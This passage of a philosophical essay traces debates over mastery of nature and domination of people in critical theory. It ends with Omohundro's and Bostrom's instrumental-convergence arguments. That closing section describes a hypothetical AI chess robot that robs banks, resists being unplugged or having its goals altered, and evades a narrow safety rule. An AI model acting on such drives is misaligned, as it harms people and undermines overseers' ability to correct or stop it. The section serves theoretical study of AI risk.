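where $\rho$ is the density of water, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $Q$ the volume flowing each second and $H$ the height of the fall. A flow of 100 cubic metres a second over a drop of 50 metres carries about 49 megawatts. The equation holds for every river, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Leiss describes this kind of mastery as casting a "veil of ideas" over everyday nature. But an engineer has to build the dam on one particular river, where people already fish, farm and own land, and the equation has no term for any of them.

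Leiss concludes that scientific mastery "cannot and does not preserve its character intact" when people put it into practice. His best example is the repeated attempt to explain society by methods borrowed from physics. He thinks those methods abstract too much from human behaviour to explain it as a whole.

As a claim about control, this is too strong. The finished dam will produce roughly the power that the equation predicts, less some losses, so the engineer's control carries over fairly well. The general availability of the knowledge does not carry over, because only somebody with the land, the money and the permits may use the river, while anyone may use the equation. Leiss needs only this weaker point, and it lets him avoid blaming science as such. He was wary of treating mechanics and the mastery of nature as one thing, because historians such as Alexandre Koyré had shown that purely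 theoretical interests drove much of the scientific revolution.

### Who gets excluded

In a passage that Denham quotes at length, Leiss writes that mastering everyday nature has generally meant, in practice, that an individual or group has "more or less complete disposition over the available natural resources" of a region. It has also meant the "partial or total exclusion of others" from the benefits, including things they need to survive. He adds that this mastery has never been complete or permanent, and that people have had to struggle constantly to keep it.

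Leiss argues that natural resources are always in some place, and somebody there controls them. Better technology makes that control more effective and the resources more valuable, so people who lack the technology or the access depend more heavily on those who have it. Power over nature thus becomes power over people, even if nobody's attitude to nature changes. Unlike the argument in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, this one requires no theory of how concepts work.

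Finlay quotes Leiss as saying that some men use superior technology to control other men, and that "a common domination of the human race over external nature" is a nonsensical notion. Leiss also supports this conclusion with Hegel's account of master and slave, in which only another self-conscious being can give a master the recognition he needs. On this account, natural things such as rivers cannot, strictly speaking, be dominated as people can.

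The two arguments are independent and differ in strength. The argument from exclusion describes what usually happens. The argument from Hegel would settle the matter by definition, so anyone who defines domination differently can ignore it. Neither shows that common mastery is nonsensical. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980, gave the whole species control over one part of external nature. Rich countries got rid of the disease first, but today nobody can exclude anyone else from the benefit of its eradication.

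### C. S. Lewis's version

Lewis (1944), a Christian writer with no connection to the Frankfurt School, gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The Abolition of Man*, a book of lectures written for the University of Durham. He says that what passes for man's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men", with nature as the means. Leiss reaches almost the same conclusion, but Finlay reports that Leiss was following Nietzsche and Marcuse.

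Lewis uses the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive to describe several kinds of power. First, some people can withhold all three from others, or sell them, which is the exclusion Leiss describes. Second, people can be targets of aeroplanes and broadcasts as well as users of them, through bombing and propaganda. Third, contraception gives the living power over future generations, because they decide who will exist and, if they practise selective breeding, what those people will be like.

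The second and third kinds do not depend on denying anyone a resource. A government may gain power over its people by giving every household a free radio, for example. Leiss's definition of everyday mastery therefore covers only part of what Lewis had in mind. It fits the unborn especially poorly, because they have no present share for anyone to take.

They also disagree about whether a better society could end the problem. Lewis says he is describing what such power "must always and essentially be", and that public ownership of factories and raw materials would modify this power without ending it. Without a world state, one nation would still have power over others, and within any state a majority or a government would have power over everyone else. Leiss makes his claim about mastery "under the conditions of the persistent social conflict" found in every society so far, so it might not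 hold in a society where that conflict had ended.

### Unreason and revolt

Leiss uses the phrase "cunning of unreason" to explain why so much rational effort produces such irrational results. The phrase reverses Hegel's "cunning of reason", the process in history by which people acting on selfish passions bring about a rational end that none of them intended. In Leiss's version, rational science and technology get caught in a "web of irrational social contradictions".

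Suppose two farmers draw water from the same aquifer. One buys a better pump, and the water table drops. The other has to buy a deeper pump or lose his crop, and then the first needs an even deeper one. Both have made sensible decisions with good engineering, but they are using up the water faster than either would like. Neither hates nature or has lost the ability to reason. Better pumps would drain the aquifer faster, but an enforceable agreement on how much to pump could stop the race.

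In this example, the cunning of unreason looks like ordinary competition, which is probably its most defensible form. Leiss means something broader, including armaments and the manipulation of opinion, and he describes social development as following "the puppetry of a hidden dynamic". This phrase leaves unclear how the dynamic works, and the dynamic isn't hidden when rivals can see each other's pumps.

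Leiss extended the idea of the "revolt of nature" from Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*. In human beings, the revolt is a violent outbreak of instincts that society has repressed for too long. Leiss thought one could also speak of a revolt of external nature if the environment could no longer renew itself under the strain of irrational technology. Denham points out that this does not require nature to have a mind or purpose. Engels had already warned that nature "takes its revenge on us" for each human conquest through unforeseen effects.

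The two revolts differ more than their shared name suggests. Angry people can direct their violence at their oppressors or at a scapegoat, and a politician can exploit it. When a fishery is depleted, the loss of fish is not aimed at anyone, and it often hurts villagers who had no part in the overfishing. So the first kind of revolt might threaten the people in charge, while the second may well strengthen them, because whoever still has fish can ask more for it.

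### Mastering the relation to nature

Leiss wants people to master the relation between humanity and nature, rather than give up mastery altogether. The idea goes back to Walter Benjamin's *One-Way Street* (1928). Benjamin asked who would trust a man with a cane who announced that education meant adults mastering children. He said education should put the relation between generations in order, and technology should do the same for the relation between human beings and nature.

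Leiss describes the task of mastering nature as "bringing under control the irrational and destructive aspects of human desires". He calls the result a liberation of nature, but he means human nature, since he thinks only conscious beings can be liberated. In terms of expected utility, Bacon wanted to give people more actions to choose from, while Leiss wants to change the utilities they assign to outcomes.

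Controlling desire sounds like what Odysseus did at the mast, and Leiss knew that repression was part of the problem. He answers that people would discipline themselves as they came to understand themselves, and that free individuals would work out together which needs mattered. That would separate his proposal from a boss telling workers to want less. But it also makes the remedy circular, and Leiss does not say where it should begin. People need a free and peaceful society to agree on their needs, but they are unlikely to get one while their destructive desires and their conflicts over resources continue.

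### A river dam

Large dams are a nearly ideal example of Leiss's argument. In *Dams as Domination*, Bocking cites remarks by Stalin in 1929, the Quebec politician Robert Bourassa in 1985 and the World Bank, about India's Narmada river, in 1987. Despite their very different politics, all three thought that a river running to the sea was going to waste. Bocking also notes that dam projects disproportionately harm indigenous peoples. A dam supplies electricity to a city by flooding a valley where other people live.

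The Soviet dams fit Leiss's account less neatly. He says that under conditions of social conflict, the natural environment always appears as actual or potential private property. Stalin's dams had no private owner, yet until 1960 the main dam-building agency was a subdivision of the secret police, because only the labour camps could supply enough workers. State ownership changed who controlled the river but did not end the control over people. Leiss can account for this because his definition allows a "social group" to do the excluding, but he has to drop his emphasis on private property. Lewis's account fits the dams more easily.

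The camps raise a further difficulty, because the prisoners lost their freedom before the dam existed. Power over people was therefore a means of controlling the river as well as a result of it. The historian Karl Wittfogel based a theory on this order of events. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957) he argued that large waterworks need central direction and large, disciplined workforces, and so tend to produce despots. If he was right, domination would follow from the size of the engineering task, whatever the society. But his thesis is much disputed, and there are clear counterexamples, such as the rice farmers of Bali, who have shared irrigation water through local associations for centuries.

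Some dams also control a river without excluding anyone from the main benefit. A dam that prevents floods protects every house downstream, including those of people who refused to pay for it. The operator still has alarming power over them, as neorepublicans would insist. But that power comes from being able to open the gates, which Leiss's account of exclusion does not cover.

### A castaway

A castaway alone on an island might dam a stream to water his beans, cut down trees and pen some goats. He would meet the first half of Leiss's definition, complete disposition over the resources of the region, but not the second, because there is nobody to exclude. So Leiss has to say that the castaway controls his island but dominates nothing outside himself. Hegel's argument leads to the same conclusion, since the stream cannot recognise the castaway as its master.

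Brennan treats domination as an attitude that people take towards nature, and someone can hold that attitude with no neighbours to exclude. The castaway would therefore dominate nature in Brennan's sense if he killed goats for amusement and saw the whole island as supplies. Leiss might find some domination within the man too, because he has to force himself to work when he would rather sleep. But most of what worried Leiss is absent when the man lives alone, since no one else profits from his self-discipline and he can stop working when he has enough beans.

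Then a second man washes ashore. The first controls the only stream, the goats and the seed, so he can set the terms on which the newcomer eats and drinks. He has done nothing more to the island, but what he acquired while alone now gives him power over the newcomer, who needs it.

Whether he uses that power depends on how the two men regard each other. If they share everything, control over the island continues without domination, which supports the social-form claim. But the first man's ability to refuse comes from having arrived first and taken what was useful, not from his intentions or any social arrangement. Bostrom's latecomers to the cosmos, who find nothing left, are in the second man's position. Someone can gain power in this way over people who have not yet appeared. Leiss does not discuss this, but it counts in favour of the structural claim.

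It is hard to tell from history which of the two explanations is right. Leiss says that social conflict has marked all forms of human society, so there is no record of a society that mastered nature without it. If the conflict caused the exclusion, ending it would help, but if the control of scarce resources keeps producing the conflict, ending it once would not be enough.

### Ecological limits

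The castaway can also ruin his island alone. If he burns wood faster than the trees grow back, he will be cold, however peaceful and rational he is. This is close to Denham's main criticism of Leiss. She thinks he cared more about human emancipation than about the state of nature, and that his picture of liberation begged the question of ecological limits. She connects this weakness to Marx and Engels, who, as the sociologist Ted Benton had argued, were reluctant to admit that nature limits how much wealth people can create.

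Leiss did mention a limit, but he described it as a limit to the "irrational exploitation" of nature. This leaves open whether a just society that used its resources rationally would also run into limits. It surely could, since ten billion people who shared everything fairly might still want more meat than the land could supply. Denham largely excuses Leiss because few theorists had yet explored the subject. That is reasonable for a book from 1972, but the argument still has a gap.

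### Leiss's later views

Leiss moved away from the Frankfurt School over the following years. He had once been, in his own words, "a true believer" in its critique of technology. According to Finlay, he came to object that the School's picture of unspoiled social relations fitted only small communities of craftspeople, and so offered no real alternative to an industrial economy. He began to distinguish techniques from technologies, which combine techniques for some purpose, and held that social organisation determines which combinations people choose. An assembly line and a cooperative workshop, for example, could use many of the same tools. This brought him closer to the social-form claim, though Finlay complained that Leiss still wrote at times as if technology had an essence apart from its uses.

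Leiss wrote a long new preface for the book's 1994 reprint, explaining why the study was still relevant. According to the publisher's description, global warming and the ozone layer had by then revived interest in the environment. McGill-Queen's University Press issued a new edition in 2023.

Leiss made his most substantial revision in 2007, when he argued that Horkheimer and Adorno had left no way out of domination because they made it part of human reason from the start. He thought it made little sense to speak of dominating nature before modern times, when up to half of all newborns could die in their first year. He kept the phrase for the project of modern science, which aims to understand natural processes well enough to reproduce and alter them. Within that project, "inventive" science supplies new products and powers, while "transformative" science spreads the habit of testing beliefs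 against evidence into law, education and politics. The Marquis de Condorcet, writing in hiding during the French Revolution, had expected the two to advance together, but Leiss thought inventive science had advanced rapidly while transformative science had stalled.

He expected the domination of nature to extend next to human genes and brains. Suppose parents can buy a better memory for their children, and the best schools have a fixed number of places. Once some parents buy it, the others have to follow or see their children lose out, and when everyone has bought it, there are still no more places. This is the same kind of race as the one between the two farmers, with inner nature in place of the aquifer.

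The 2007 position is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Domination of Nature* that people had tried to master everyday nature at every stage of their history. The two are compatible if the earlier claim is about who gets the land and water, and the later one is about how much anybody can do with them. A Bronze Age chief could keep a family away from a well but could do nothing about a drought. On that reading, exclusion is far older than modern science. Science has increased the number and value of the things people can withhold.

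## Labour, reason or class society: the dispute within critical theory

Leiss's 2007 complaint that Horkheimer and Adorno had left no way out of domination was part of an old dispute. Critical theorists mostly agree that the mastery of nature and the domination of people are connected, but they have never agreed on whether either could end. Some blame class society, which people could change, while others blame a way of reasoning. Jürgen Habermas, the best-known critical theorist of the next generation, thought that technical control of nature comes with labour and will last as long as humans do.

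### Marx on necessity

Critical theorists inherited the problem from Karl Marx. In *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published from his manuscripts in 1894, Marx writes that people must wrestle with nature to satisfy their wants "under all possible modes of production", including communism. He argues that freedom in this area can only mean that the producers regulate their exchange with nature together, rationally and with as little effort as possible. The true realm of freedom, in which people develop their abilities for their own sake, begins where necessary work stops, so its basic prerequisite is a shorter working day.

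The argument has two premises: people have material needs in every society, and they can meet those needs only by working on nature. The struggle with nature is therefore permanent. To derive the domination of people from this, Marx also needs the premise that some people own the means of production and others have to work for them, which is true only of some societies. He criticises economists for blurring this difference when they treat tools as capital by nature, and land as landed property by nature. A spade, for example, is capital only when its owner hires someone else to dig with it for the owner's profit.

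Marx's wording is also more modest than his reputation suggests. In his sentence, the producers bring their exchange with nature, rather than nature itself, under common control. Benjamin and Leiss later proposed something close to this as an alternative to mastery.

Still, Marx gives even a classless society reasons to produce more than it currently needs. He says some surplus labour must always remain, as insurance against accidents and to keep up with growing needs and a growing population. He also expects wants to expand as society develops, and he names no point at which they would stop. The shorter working day favours producing less, since people who value their free time will give up some goods to get it. But common ownership does not determine whether they would value it enough to offset their growing wants.

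### Horkheimer before and after 1940

In the 1930s Horkheimer took roughly Marx's view. He thought that there was too little mastery of nature and that it was in the wrong hands. Denham quotes a 1935 essay in which Horkheimer complains that nobody exercises domination over nature according to a unified plan. Individuals, groups and nations use it in their struggles against one another, so the struggle drives the supposed masters. Two years later he wrote that unemployment, economic crises and militarisation no longer came from a shortage of technical means, but from opposed interests that controlled those means and stopped people from applying them fully.

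By 1940 Horkheimer wrote that reason frees human beings from the fetters of nature, but that this entitles them to comprehend nature, not to dominate it. The historian Wolf Schäfer therefore distinguishes two Horkheimers, an orthodox Marxist and a disenchanted philosopher who had lost faith in both technology and the future. Denham sees more continuity. She points out that the mastery he had approved of always lay in a socialist future, which by the 1940s he could no longer imagine. In her view, he now objected to the scale of the destruction and the lack of any meaningful aim.

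Denham is right that Horkheimer blamed society throughout, but she plays down how much his ideal changed. In 1937 he looked forward to a condition in which "whatever man wills is also necessary". By 1947, in *Eclipse of Reason*, he was asking for a spirit of humility towards nature. A good plan, democratically made, would have satisfied the first ideal, but not the second if the planners still saw the natural world as a stock of supplies.

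Horkheimer states most plainly that the cause is social in *Eclipse of Reason*. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998), an essay on how to read *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, collects several of these statements. Horkheimer says that the world became a world of means because of how methods of production developed. He says that people's eagerness to extend their power into "two infinities, the microcosm and the universe" arises from the structure of society and not directly from their own nature. Humanity's attack on whatever it excludes from itself, he argues, likewise arises from relations among people.

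This argument has a gap. Horkheimer offers two explanations, innate human qualities and interhuman relationships, and rejects the first. But someone could also reject the first and still deny that society is to blame. Omohundro claims that resources help with almost any goal, which would hold even for a being with no human instincts and no society. Horkheimer was arguing against people who thought aggression was innate, and he had no reason in 1947 to consider this possibility.

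Horkheimer did explain why the exploitation never stops. In *The Revolt of Nature*, a chapter of *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he says that nature has become the object of a total exploitation with "no aim set by reason, and therefore no limit". The "therefore" depends on his assumption that people with a rational aim would know how much is enough, as a cook with a recipe knows how much flour to buy. Omohundro and Bostrom think that most aims would set no such limit, because even an agent with a definite aim could usually do a little better, or be a little surer of success, with more resources. If they are right, giving humanity a purpose again would limit what it takes only if a limited amount could satisfy that purpose.

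### Marcuse's other science

Herbert Marcuse, Leiss's teacher, had belonged to Horkheimer's institute in exile and stayed in America after the war. Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, took the social explanation further than Horkheimer had and applied it to the concepts of physics. His argument comes to this:

1. Modern science describes nature by what scientists can measure and leaves out any purposes that things might have.
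2. A description of this kind presents nature as material that people can organise for practically any end, even before anyone has built a machine.
3. Nature did not force this approach on anyone. It is a "specific, socio-historical project", which took shape in a society organised around control.
4. A society at peace with itself would therefore pursue a different project, and its science would arrive at "essentially different concepts of nature" and establish different facts.

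Marcuse anticipated the objection that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well. He replies that this neutrality is itself a positive feature of the technology, because material that anyone can use for any purpose suits a society that aims to put everything to use. He also argues that while science was reducing matter to its measurable qualities, a parallel change in society was freeing people from serfdom and relating them to each other as units of labour power, which employers could count in hours.

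The parallel is striking, but it is weak evidence that society gave science its form. Marcuse asks whether the connection might be "simply the work of sociological hindsight". He says he is not concerned with the historical relation between science and society at the start of the modern period, though that is where one would look for an answer. His best example is that Galileo observed the same stars as the ancients, but a different social reality opened up new ways of observing them. This shows that society can affect what scientists look for, but not that it affects what they find.

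Much therefore depends on what Marcuse means by different facts. He denies wanting a "qualitative physics" or a return to purposes in nature, and he grants that modern science has far greater objective validity than anything before it. Presumably the equation for the power of falling water would still hold in a pacified world. The alternative he describes later in the book is surprisingly practical, and it requires new priorities and new machines but the same arithmetic. Scientists would calculate the least labour with which a society could meet everyone's vital needs, or how far it could reduce anxiety by caring for the sick and the old. Engineers would design machines to serve such ends, which people now consider, if at all, only when deciding how to use the machines.

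Marcuse writes that pacification presupposes the mastery of nature, but he distinguishes two kinds of mastery, "a repressive and a liberating one". The liberating kind reduces misery, violence and cruelty, including the suffering in nature itself, which he refuses to accept as permanent. Relieving wild animals of hunger and disease would presumably involve a great deal of control, so his two kinds differ in their purpose and not in how much they interfere. He does say that pacification might require people to have less power overall, and he warns that moving technological power from private groups to a state and a central plan would not remove the problem.

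Elsewhere in the book Marcuse sounds less hopeful. "Reason, as conceptual thought and behavior, is necessarily mastery, domination," he writes, because to bring particular cases under a general concept is already to gain control of them. This would be true in any society. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg finds two strands in Marcuse. In one, technical reason serves domination under capitalism, and in the other it does so by its nature. Feenberg is not convinced that Marcuse reconciled them, and it is hard to see how he could have, because if forming concepts is domination, a pacified society could change only the purpose of that domination.

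Marcuse also quotes the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who warned that people can't easily free themselves by transferring slavery to other beings, whether humans, animals or machines, because ruling over machines is still ruling. On this view, even if automation ended toil, it would not end domination, since people would keep the habits of masters. Adorno had the same worry about conquering empty stars.

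### Habermas's reply

Habermas published "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" in 1968, for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. It is a polite essay, but it rejects the most ambitious part of Marcuse's book. According to *Habermas and the Light of Reason*, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, this was where he began to give up the goal of ending the human domination of nature by means of a more benign technology. His reasons were these:

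1. Labour is purposive-rational action, in which people choose means to an end and correct them in the light of the results.
2. Technology takes over the functions of labour from the human body one after another.
3. People will have to labour to survive as long as their bodies are organised as they are.
4. Technical control of nature is therefore a project of the human species as a whole, and a new society could not replace it with something essentially different.

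He relied on the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen for the step about the body. In a sequence that looks the same whoever is in power, tools first strengthened or replaced the hands and legs, then machines supplied the energy, then instruments extended the senses, and finally computers began to take over the work of the brain.

Habermas denied Marcuse's premise that the controlling approach to nature belongs to one kind of society. He thought Marcuse was describing another attitude, in which people encounter nature as a partner in conversation instead of an object. He saw the appeal of this attitude but did not think it could replace technology, which people would still need to meet their practical needs.

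Marcuse would deny that labour settles what form science must take. He had already met a version of the argument in the psychologist Jean Piaget, who derived the abstractions of mathematics and physics from the general coordination of human action, and ultimately from inherited reflexes. Marcuse could not see why coordinating actions had to be inherently mathematical, unless one was already thinking of the operations of modern physics. The same objection applies to Habermas, because people could need some technology without needing this particular one. Gehlen's series includes both the ventilator and the guided missile, each of which replaces something a body does, but it does not explain why a society builds more of one than of the other.

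Much of the disagreement disappears if Marcuse meant only new priorities and new designs. Habermas can accept those, and Marcuse can accept that any society needs reliable knowledge of causes. They would still disagree about whether a technical system can be a form of domination in itself or only through the role people give it. Marcuse's position is stronger here. When managers install an assembly line that sets every worker's pace from a control room, they are choosing a relation of command along with a device, and calling the device neutral would leave out that relation.

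Habermas distinguished labour from interaction, or communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding about norms. Labour can become more rational by gaining more effective control, and interaction by removing the barriers to free discussion. For him, the fault lies instead in letting the standards of labour displace those of discussion. Engineers can work out how many minutes a new motorway would save, but citizens should argue about whether that is worth destroying a neighbourhood. A government that presents this too as a calculation takes the decision away from them. Habermas thought this was becoming normal, as states came to see politics as the technical job of keeping the economy stable. In the Suhrkamp collection *Technology and Science as »Ideology«*, which contains the essay, he considers how citizens could bring technical control back under their own consensus.

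Habermas's argument supports a limited structural claim. If he is right, every species that lives by labour will try to control its surroundings, whatever its politics. But action that corrects itself by its results need not lead to acquisition. A thermostat, for example, corrects itself this way without acquiring anything. To explain an unlimited appetite for resources, the argument would need a further premise about the goal of labour or about rivals, which Habermas does not provide.

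His solution also has a drawback. Since only beings who can speak take part in interaction, everything else in nature is left to technical control. Suppose a country's citizens discuss factory farming freely and vote to keep it. On his 1968 account, it is hard to find anything wrong with how the pigs are treated. Horkheimer and Marcuse would say that this is still domination, even though the citizens agreed to it.

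Commentators disagree about whether Marcuse or Habermas was more faithful to the tradition. The sociologist Ben Agger argued in 1976 that Marcuse's position reflects Marx's thinking, and that Habermas's leads to an un-Marxian reformism. The passage in *Capital* supports Habermas, at least on the permanence of labour. Iijima (2025), in *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn*, sees less of a break between the two, arguing that Habermas's theory of communication grew out of his criticism of Marcuse, which was an attempt to rescue Marcuse's theory from its limitations.

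### Bookchin: people first

Murray Bookchin, the American anarchist who founded social ecology, disagreed with Marx as well. In *Nature and Ideology* he says that the idea of nature as an object for man to dominate stems from the domination of human by human. He reasons that people understand nature on the model of their own society. People who lived under chiefs and patriarchs learned to think of nature as something to command, and those who live under corporations come to see an ecosystem as a kind of corporation, or as plumbing for energy. In *What is Social Ecology?* he describes a mentality that people have used for centuries to justify dominating each other "and, by extension," nature.

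In *Freedom and Necessity in Nature*, Bookchin attacks the view of nature as a harsh realm of necessity. He thinks it leaves people with a choice between submitting to nature and conquering it, and that the conquest may well involve some people subjugating others in the name of eventually freeing everyone. This is a fair warning about what revolutionaries might do with Marx's passage, but a weaker objection to Marx's premise, which requires only that people have to work to eat, even if they enjoy the work.

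Bookchin's claim is about where the idea of dominating nature came from, which limits what it can prove. An idea may outlive its origin, as many religious customs have, so ending hierarchy might not end the wish to dominate nature. People can also damage nature without that idea. The two farmers who drain their aquifer by competing to pump it need no such idea, and neither needs power over the other. To cover such cases, Bookchin would have to argue that the rivalry itself comes from hierarchy.

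### Is the thesis of the 1940s fatalistic?

In the 1980s Habermas made a more serious charge against his teachers, that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* amounts to a "totalizing self-critique of reason" and so undermines its own reasoning. Philosophers call this a performative contradiction, meaning that making the statement conflicts with its content, as when someone says aloud that they cannot speak. The book's critique also implies fatalism, since people could hardly reason their way out of domination if reasoning caused it.

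The charge assumes that Horkheimer and Adorno condemn reason as such, which *Redeeming Reason* denies. According to the essay, they traced the corruption of reason to social domination, so reason could recover if domination ended. Their notorious phrase about the identity of domination and reason comes directly after a sentence about a humanity that no longer distorts anything because nothing distorts it. They also wrote that the market economy had ruined reason, which implies that reason was not corrupt from the start. To the end of his career, Adorno still described a condition without domination as a real possibility.

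This is enough to show that they did not mean to be fatalists. It is harder to say whether their argument leaves room for hope. The essay cites Joseph Schmucker's observation that, throughout recorded history, people have struggled with nature inside societies already marked by domination. That is true, but it cannot show whether the struggle with nature caused the domination or the domination caused the struggle. The essay also finds early elements of capitalism across several thousand years of history. The older the social form being blamed, the harder it is to distinguish from the human condition. Besides, Bookchin helped to found the Institute for Social Ecology, and this reading brings Horkheimer and Adorno very close to his position. The essay acknowledges that it is one-sided and that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* contradicts itself on several crucial questions.

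It attributes to Horkheimer and Adorno the view that domination of other people, of oneself and of outer nature forms a single whole, so people must overcome all three to overcome any. Combined with Marx's premise that the struggle with nature never ends, this view would make freedom impossible unless people can struggle with nature without dominating it. Horkheimer and Adorno must have believed that they can, but they gave no worked example.

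Later scholars have continued to defend the book. Pimenta (2024) finds its hopeful side in the remembrance of nature and rejects the common view that it is fatalistic or politically resigned. Strazzeri (2025), in *Adornian 'Meditations' on the Domination of Nature*, disputes Axel Honneth's similar view that Adorno left society trapped in the logic of domination. She appeals to climate protesters who target works of art, and to Horkheimer's view that aesthetic experience can reach beyond the existing order.

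Other defenders accept the contradiction. In the introduction to *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), a special issue of the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory, Fabian Freyenhagen suggests that a performative contradiction is sometimes the right way to show what nobody can simply state. He has also written a polemic called "Why Professor Habermas would fail a class on *Dialectic of Enlightenment*". Plamen Andreev, a contributor to the special issue, reads the book's extreme language as deliberate exaggeration, meant to make readers experience a society that is painfully real and yet false. These readings defend the book as a piece of writing but weaken its thesis. If the remark that mind cannot exist without mastering nature is an exaggeration, nobody can use it as a premise or infer from it whether domination could end.

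*Domination by nature* (2025), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, takes the book's central claim to be that active domination over nature ultimately leads to passive domination by nature. The article's subtitle calls this an unresolved tension in the Frankfurt School. One difficulty is that if mastery is bad because it brings back domination by nature, then it was reasonable to want to escape nature's power, and the critic of mastery seems to share the masters' goal. This difficulty depends largely on what "nature" means in "domination by nature". It could mean drought and disease, people's own unruly impulses, or a society that has come to feel as unalterable as the weather.

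In *Regressing to Nature*, Stubenrauch (2026) combines the last two of these meanings and argues that the better people suppress their own impulses in order to master outer nature, the less they can tell what they are mastering it for, until mastery becomes its own purpose. This helps explain Horkheimer's remark about exploitation without aim or limit. In capitalism, the owners of the technology then offer consumer goods and entertainment as relief to people whom this discipline has left unhappy. When those disappoint, in a crisis, fascist movements offer the satisfactions of violence instead. People give in to their impulses, but on terms that others set, and the economic order comes to look like a fact of nature.

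Stubenrauch responds to the Marxists John Bellamy Foster and Brett Clark, who think *Dialectic of Enlightenment* is useless for understanding ecological crises because it considers only what the mastery of nature does to society. They prefer Marx's idea of labour as a metabolism between society and nature, which they argue the drive to accumulate capital has disrupted. Their remedy, taken almost word for word from the passage in *Capital*, is for associated producers to regulate this metabolism rationally. Stubenrauch accepts most of this diagnosis but asks why people don't carry out a reorganisation that is both rational and necessary for their survival. His answer is the false comforts that Horkheimer and Adorno described. "Sustainable" shopping, for example, lets a worried person feel that buying the right product is already a response to climate change.

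On this account, domination persists because particular groups benefit from it and have learned to make it bearable, so it is not inevitable. But if the theory explains people's failure to revolt by claiming that every dissatisfaction leads to consumption or fascism, it is unclear who is left to reorganise society. The theory is then fatalistic in practice, even if it allows for change in principle.

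The table places the main positions among four answers: pursuing any goal is enough to produce domination, pursuing a goal is enough under certain conditions, competition is responsible, or a particular kind of society is responsible.

| Author | Could the domination of nature end? | Closest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marx | The struggle with nature could not, but the rule of owners over workers could | A particular kind of society |
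| Horkheimer in the 1930s | A common plan would turn it into a mastery that served everyone | Competition, kept going by class society |
| Horkheimer in 1947 | Yes, if relations among people changed | A particular kind of society |
| Marcuse | Repressive mastery could end, and a liberating mastery would remain | A particular kind of society, though some passages blame reason itself |
| Habermas | Technical control could not, but its hold over public decisions could | Certain conditions (a species that must labour) for control of nature, and a particular kind of society for the domination of people |
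| Bookchin | Yes, if people abolished hierarchy | A particular kind of society |
| Horkheimer and Adorno, as Habermas reads them | No | Close to "any goal", since reason itself is at fault |
| Horkheimer and Adorno, as *Redeeming Reason* reads them | Yes, together with the domination of people and of oneself | A particular kind of society |

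## The argument that any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

Habermas's argument from labour can explain why people control their surroundings, but not why they would keep acquiring more resources. Omohundro offers an explanation that involves neither labour nor class.

### A robot that plays chess

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has an instrumental reason to get both. It could do so by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Its builders never mentioned either crime, but the utility function does not penalize them.

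The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. Most goals need physical resources. Even a system that only calculates uses space, time, matter and free energy.
2. With more of these resources, a system can usually bring about an outcome that scores higher on its own utility function.
3. A rational system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, so it will seek more resources.
4. A simple utility function gives no weight to harm, so the system will take resources from other people whenever that works best.

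Omohundro lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways of taking resources. Domination is one method among several here, not a taste for power. The chess-playing robot would trade with an owner too strong to rob and rob one too weak to resist, because it chooses a method only by the effect on future chess games. Omohundro also says that resources can be gained harmlessly by finding new uses for what already exists, such as solar energy.

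The same reasoning implies that the robot would be hard to stop. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its owners made it value checkers as well, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist that too.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more. He applied it to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria as well as machines. The conditional is hard to dispute, but it applies only where more resources would help. It also states what a system should do, given its goal, while Omohundro is predicting what systems will do. Most objections concern one of these two points.

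### What "unless explicitly counteracted" concedes

Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which makes acquisition a default rather than a necessity. A robot whose utility function penalized robbery heavily enough would not rob banks, and it would still be rational. In 2013 he recommended adding "prosocial terms" to utility functions, along with laws and enforcement for machines like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. His structural claim therefore depends on builders and lawmakers leaving out such safeguards.

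Omohundro did not think the remedy was easy. In his Memphis talk, he suggested that a system given a kind of revulsion against modifying itself might build a second machine to run the modified program. He also described a rule that kept the chess robot ten feet away from cash machines. The robot could still rob people just beyond that distance, and money would be just as useful to it. By 2016 he had seen no evidence that designing safe goals was extremely hard, but he warned that simple proposals tend to produce the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

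The definition also makes the claim hard to test. When a system stops acquiring resources, a defender can say that something in its goal counteracted the drive, while a critic can say the drive never existed. A thermostat, for example, does not seek more electricity, even though nobody built in anything to counteract such a drive. The two sides can settle the dispute only if they say beforehand which goals produce the tendency.

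### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom separates two ideas that Omohundro's example of a chess robot combines. One is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence could, with some qualifications, be paired with any final goal. A superintelligent machine might therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only goal, and its intelligence would not by itself give it a better one.

His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. If he is right, people can predict something about a superintelligent machine even if they know almost nothing about its final goal.

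Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because people file tax returns without feeling an urge to. The distinction matters in practice because hunger persists when there is no food, while an instrumental reason to get something lapses once it stops being useful. If more memory would not help the chess robot win another game, the robot would not still crave it. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point: a machine can secure matter and energy without being greedy, and the danger comes from its securing them.

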